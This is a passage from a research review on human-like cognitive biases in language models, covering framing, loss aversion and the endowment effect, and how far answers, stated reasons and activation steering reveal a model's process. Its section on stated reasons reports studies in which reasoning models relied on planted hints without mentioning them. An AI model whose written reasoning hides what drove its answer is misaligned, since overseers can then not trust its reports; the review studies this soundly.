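The contract question is better evidence of an error. A company selling computers for delivery in two years must choose between a fixed price of $1,200 and the market price at delivery. Costs rise with inflation, so the market price is safer in real terms. The models chose the market price every time when the description stressed real profit, but in 60 percent of answers when it stressed dollar amounts. Among people, the share choosing the market price fell from 81 to 59 percent, so the framing shifted the models as a group in the same direction but more strongly.

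The study reports only totals over the six models, so it can't show whether GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5, or whether the 60 percent comes from a few models that always chose the fixed price. The models' familiarity with the material also limits the results. Some replies identified the scenario as an example of money illusion, and a few mentioned the 1997 survey.

### How old the tested models are

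Most of the models in this research are generations behind those of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. None of the studies above tested any of these three. Even recent papers can rely on old models. *Bias by Necessity*, a paper on anchoring from May 2026, describes its 12 models as "frontier", but they include GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 3 8B. The money-illusion study and the pricing experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used much newer models, but neither tested the endowment effect or sample-size neglect.

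The older results probably understate how well current models can answer belief questions. Models that prove new theorems can easily do the calculation behind the hospital problem, so checking only whether they give the correct answer is unlikely to reveal much. Harder versions, such as weighing summarised evidence against a list of tosses, are more likely to reveal a remaining weakness.

Better mathematical ability is no basis for predicting how a model will answer preference questions, because mathematics doesn't determine what a mug should be worth to its owner. The trends by model generation, size and thinking mode don't agree either, so anyone who needs to know whether a current model shows the endowment effect has to test that model.

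## What the answers show about a model's reasoning

Researchers who run these tests often want to describe the process behind a model's answer. They may say that the model is averse to losses, or that it judges samples by resemblance. They can't tell from a score whether such a claim is true, because different processes can lead to the same answer.

### From the same answer to the same process

The usual inference has three steps:

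1. The model gives the answer that most people give.
2. People give that answer because of a certain process.
3. Therefore the model has that process too.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because the second premise is only about people. A pocket calculator and a child who has memorised the times tables both answer that 7 × 8 is 56, but only the calculator computes it.

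An answer is stronger evidence for one explanation when the other explanations make that answer less likely. Suppose a loss-averse model would refuse to swap its mug in 90 percent of runs. If a model that had only learned how people write about their belongings would refuse just as often, a refusal wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations. If the second model would refuse in only 30 percent of runs, a refusal would triple the odds in favour of loss aversion.

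The second premise is also doubtful for the endowment effect, since Chapman and colleagues found that more loss-averse people did not show a bigger gap between selling and buying prices. In the auctions in *Engineering Simplicity*, describing the payoffs as losses increased the average shortfall in the models' bids from 2.67 to 3.44, whereas a simple version of loss aversion predicts a decrease.

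In the hospital problem, a model could answer "about the same" because it judges by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman thought people do, or because it picks the middle option as the safe one. Asking which hospital records more boys over the whole year can separate these explanations. A model that judges by resemblance should get this right, while one that habitually picks the middle option will again answer "about the same".

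### Rival explanations

At least five explanations could account for a human-like answer, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | How it produces the answer | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | People write about owners who keep and praise their things, and the model continues in the same way | The effect varies with the story and wording, and is present before chat training |
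| Learned concepts | The model has formed a concept, such as loss, that works much like the human one | The effect carries over to new stories, and changing the concept inside the model changes all the answers that depend on it |
| Imitation of a person | The model answers as the character in the prompt would | The effect changes with the character |
| Recall | The model reproduces the published result of a known problem | The effect is weaker in parallel forms |
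| Trained norms | Later training rewards answers that people find fair or sensible | The effect appears or changes with that training |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, chat training may teach a model which character to play. The difference between word patterns and learned concepts is also a matter of degree, because a model can only learn a concept of loss from its training data. A concept differs from a word pattern in that it works in situations unlike those in the training data.

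### Could language cause the effects in people?

Suri and colleagues began from the premise that a language model is incapable of loss aversion, or of any feeling. Since ChatGPT still gave human-like answers, they considered three possibilities:

- Patterns in language are enough to produce the effects in models, and may also help to produce them in people.
- Language produces the effects in models, but in people it only triggers other processes, such as saving mental effort.
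- Models use the patterns in language to form abstract concepts like those behind the effects in people.

Suri and colleagues leave the choice between these to future work, but the first is their most original suggestion. To support it, they cite research in which framing effects seemed to disappear when people read the problem in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that a foreign language creates emotional distance, but they suggest that the associations between words may simply be weaker in a language people learned later.

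The main objection to using models as evidence that language causes the endowment effect is that people wrote the training text. If owners value their mugs more for some reason unrelated to language, their writing will still reflect this, and a model will learn the pattern. The effect should therefore appear in models whether or not language causes it in people.

The premise that a language model lacks loss aversion is also open to question. Economists usually define loss aversion as the extra weight that losses have in choices, and a model's choices can show such a weight, though a model may well lack loss aversion if the term means a feeling. GPT-3.5 also had further training on human feedback, so its answers don't isolate the effect of language patterns.

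### The same odds in different stories

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether the story around a risky choice changes what language models choose when the odds stay the same. The study is about prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and take more risks when they face losses. Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking.

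Each story offered a certain half point, a 50 percent chance of one point, or a 25 percent chance of two points, so all three options were worth half a point on average. One version described the points as gains and the other as a way to limit or reverse a loss. Each model answered each version 25 times. Prospect theory predicts fewer safe choices in the loss version:

| Story | Safe choices, loss version | Safe choices, gain version |
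|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8% | 89% |
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% |
| Maritime crisis | 24% | 55% |
| Business merger | 66% | 62% |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% |
| Career change | 87% | 42% |

Three stories fit the prediction, two show little difference, and the career story shows the opposite of the prediction in all five models. Payne argues that results would not vary this much between stories if the models were repeating the textbook rule "gamble when you are losing". This is a good argument against simple recall, and the variation fits word patterns or imitation better.

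The championship result is weak evidence of loss aversion, however, because the two versions differ in more than their wording. The average number of points is equal across the options, but the options are not equally useful to a coach who wants the title. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left and the safe option guarantees a half-point lead. The coach should take it, since the other options often leave the game tied. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so saving half a point is worthless. GPT-4o gave much the same reason for choosing an all-out attack.

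Payne also translated the border story into French, and the framing effect was smaller in all five models. For GPT-4o, the difference in average risk score between the two versions fell from 0.43 to 0.12, on a scale where 2 means always taking the riskiest option. This fits the idea that associations are weaker in a language with less training text, but one translated story with 25 runs per version is too little evidence to establish it.

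When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, the framing effect vanished. In 200 runs each, o3 always answered that the options were equally good, and GPT-4o did so 196 times. Payne concludes that the bias is tied to language. But the symbolic prompt also set the value of a change equal to its size and asked for the action with the highest expected value. It therefore both removed the story and instructed the models not to weigh losses more than gains. A better control would keep the story and add the same rule, for example that only the average number of points matters. If the framing effect disappeared there too, the rule would be enough to explain Payne's result.

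The written reasons show that arithmetic alone doesn't remove the effect. According to Payne, in about 85 percent of its runs on the military stories, o3 calculated that the options had equal averages, yet its choices still tended to follow the frame. Since the calculation ends in a tie, the story can still determine the choice.

### Loss aversion in choices and in ratings

Marks and Vollberg (2026) measured loss aversion more directly in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked nine chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to choose between gambles and certain amounts of up to £12. The estimated weight of losses relative to gains, λ, ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people.

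In the simple theory of the endowment effect, loss aversion of this size would put the selling price between 12 percent below and 59 percent above the chooser's price. If a model's selling price were twice its chooser's price, the gap would probably need another explanation.

Other evidence suggests that framing effects don't require much loss aversion either. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, loss wording made models choose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often. That study and Marks and Vollberg's both tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, but these models are poor cases for comparing framing with loss aversion. Their choices in Marks and Vollberg's test followed the expected payoffs only loosely, which makes their λ hard to interpret.

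Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing each amount would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at almost +50, but losses of the same size at about −26. In similar experiments, people rate gains and losses about equally intensely.

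The ratings depended heavily on context. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated all the amounts in a single prompt, their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. GPT-5 nano no longer gave extra weight to gains, and Kimi gave slightly more weight to losses. A formula based on the models' own ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than one based on money, so the ratings are poor evidence of what drives the choices. Part of the mismatch may come from comparison, since every choice puts two options side by side.

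In the same study, a version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat training also rated gains more strongly than losses, averaging +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Chat training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of this pattern, though these results come from an earlier round with slightly different prompts. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the training text may be responsible, because positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. If so, patterns in language can also push models away from the human result, which complicates Suri and colleagues' first possibility.

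### Before and after chat training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment that helps to separate word patterns from trained norms. They started with two models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They trained each model separately on two collections of instructions with good replies, and ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds. They then measured 32 biases, including the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' test.

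If the instructions caused the biases, models with the same instructions should have similar bias scores. If pretraining caused them, models built from the same pretrained model should have similar bias scores. The researchers tested both ways of grouping the models with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. The silhouette score was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instructions, and 0.014 for random grouping.

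Pretraining therefore mattered more, but a score of 0.104 still means a lot of overlap. Instruction training also had an effect. On one of the reasoning biases, both models scored close to zero before it. After training on their original instructions, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Instruction training seems able to bring out a bias whose direction depends largely on the pretrained model.

The experiment doesn't rule out trained norms as an explanation for the reversed price gap in Qwen3. It used example replies rather than human feedback, and training on human feedback may more strongly influence what a model treats as a fair price. The two pretrained models also differ in design, so the difference in their results may not come from their pretraining text alone.

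### Whether a stated reason is evidence

A model's explanation of a choice may not show how it made that choice. ChatGPT cited the original coin's historical significance both when it kept that coin and when it gave it away, so that reason alone can't have determined the choice. When a model explains a choice it has already made, it may produce whatever explanation sounds plausible.

Reasoning written before the answer is better evidence, because the later words depend on it. Researchers often test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer by adding a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", to a multiple-choice question. They take the runs in which the model switches to D and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described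 such influences much more reliably than non-reasoning models.

Reasoning models can rely on hints without mentioning them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. In the hospital problem, a remembered answer is like a helpful hint, so a model that doesn't mention having seen the problem may still be relying on memory.

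*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes measuring faithfulness by counting how often a model mentions a hint, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. A model may also mention a hint only when it checks its answer at the end, without having used it. Counting mentions can therefore underestimate or overestimate how faithful the reasoning is.

#### An experiment with known preferences

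The hint test checks for one influence at a time. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead compared models' measured preferences with the reasons the models gave for choosing between goods. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind. "Macbeth", for example, chose between condos that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave every feature a random weight between −100 and 100, so a character might prefer low ceilings.

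They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. The experiment had two measurements:

1. The models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers calculated from these which weights the models were actually using.
2. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature.

After GPT-4o was trained on the characters' choices, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without that training it was only 0.10, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result. When the researchers also trained the model on examples of accurate reports, the correlation for other characters rose to 0.74.

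The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so correlations of 0.54 and 0.74 correspond to 29 and 55 percent. A model's report about its preferences is therefore informative but far from sufficient. The researchers trained these preferences into the model, and the agreement could be worse for preferences it already had. However, Plunkett and colleagues report that training on accurate reports also improved the model's descriptions of its existing preferences.

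The same method would suit the endowment effect. A tester could train a model on choices in which ownership has a known weight, positive for some characters and zero for others, and then ask the model how much ownership mattered to each character. If "sentimental value" appeared equally often in its answers for both groups, there would be little reason to trust its explanations in ordinary tests.

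### The "intuitive" and "analytical" labels

Bini and colleagues asked each model to label its own reasoning. They treat the label "analytical" as a sign of "system 2 thinking", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. On preference questions, answers labeled analytical were about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational.

The model labeled its own answer after giving its choice and explanation, so the label may describe how the answer looks rather than how the model reached it. An answer that fits expected utility theory looks like the result of a calculation, so "analytical" is a natural label for it even if the model calculated nothing.

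The same doubt applies to their analysis of role priming. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of answers labeled analytical by 11.4 points and the share with high stated confidence by 6.6 points. The estimated effect of priming on the answers shrank when the researchers controlled for both, so they conclude that priming works partly through confidence and type of reasoning. But an instruction that mentions expected utility could change the answer and the label separately, which would also shrink the estimated effect.

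Long written reasoning also doesn't prove that a model deliberated in the human sense. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that bias did not reliably decline as models used more reasoning tokens. The token limit was a poor guide to how many they used, since GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions, although with so few questions the result just missed significance (p = 0.057).

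### Changing the prompt

Researchers can intervene by changing one thing and checking whether the answers change. Bini and colleagues' rational-investor prompt raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, averaged over twelve models. The increase on belief questions is significant only at the 10 percent level. Asking the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on belief questions.

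These changes show that the role influences the answers, as imitation predicts. They don't show that the models reasoned better, because the prompt named the theory the researchers used to score the preference questions. The effect was also small, which suggests that the human-like answers did not come mainly from a role that one sentence can replace.

Instructions that included a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not improve answers to three questions about prospect theory. When another version added a summary of prospect theory and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20, so some of the change was towards answers that were neither rational nor human-like.

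Bini and colleagues suspect that information overload made the answers worse. The models may instead have copied the behaviour in the summary despite the warning, much as the models in Yechiam and Tarabeih's study copied the people they had read about. A tester could compare the summary with an equally long text about something else, and with a summary of an invented theory that describes the opposite choices. If overload is the cause, the answers should get worse with all three texts, but if the models are copying, their choices should follow whichever theory the summary describes.

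### Changing the model's activations

A prompt can influence a model simply by revealing what the tester expects. *Sparks of Rationality* compares prompting with a more direct intervention on activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. In one condition, Tak and colleagues described an emotion, such as fear, in the prompt. In the other, they added a pattern associated with the emotion to the activations of the smaller Qwen3, and could vary its strength.

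In people, fear tends to reduce risk-taking. When the prompt described even mild fear, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds were. Changing the model's activations had a smaller effect. The model still gambled more often when the expected payoff was higher, and it became gradually more cautious as the change got stronger.

The written reasoning also differed between the two methods. The researchers call the reasoning after the prompt "thinking about emotion" and illustrate it with the line "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". When they altered the model's activations, the reasoning itself took on an emotional tone, which they call "emotional thinking". The extreme answers after the prompt look like imitation, based on a general belief about how frightened people behave.

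Altered activations are better evidence that something inside the model affects its choices, but they don't show that the model feels fear, because the added pattern may also carry related associations, such as the vocabulary of danger. Their effects were also less reliable than those of the prompts, which matched the direction of the human results more strongly over all the tasks. On gambles with unknown odds, though, only the altered activations matched that direction. Sadness makes people less averse to such gambles, but the prompt made the model more averse to them.

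Neither method reliably changed the sign of this model's reversed price gap. But sadness is a weak test here because it often reverses the gap in people too.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one set of prompts | How often the model gives each answer to those prompts | Why it does so, and whether other wordings would change the result |
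| Consistent answers across parallel forms | That the answers depend on something the forms share, such as ownership or sample size | Whether the process resembles the human one |
| A response to an intervention | That the thing the tester changed can influence the answer | Whether it has the same influence in an ordinary run |
| An internal measurement | That the model's activations contain certain information, such as who owns the mug | Whether the model uses that information to answer |

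Internal measurements are most useful when combined with the other kinds of evidence. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) combines them to study anchoring. It measures how an irrelevant number shifts the probabilities of all possible answers, and how much that part of the prompt contributes to the shift. It also cautions that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence that their processes are equivalent. In a valuation test, its method could show whether a price depends more on the words "you own this mug" or on the word "minimum".

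To show that loss aversion causes an endowment effect in a model, a tester would need several results. The model's selling price should exceed its buying price across many wordings, and the model should also give losses extra weight in gambles. Models with more loss aversion should have larger gaps between the two prices. An intervention that increases the weight of losses in gambles should also widen the price gap for mugs, without the prompt mentioning loss aversion or the endowment effect. None of the studies above has tested all of these predictions.

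This kind of evidence is easier to get for sample size, because the correct calculation gives exact predictions. If a model uses the number of births, changing that number in the prompt, or only in the model's written reasoning, should change its estimate by the calculated amount. Li and colleagues' coin-toss study came close to this test. The estimates followed the written counts even when those counts were wrong, which is good evidence that the written count helped determine the answer, whatever explanation the model might give.
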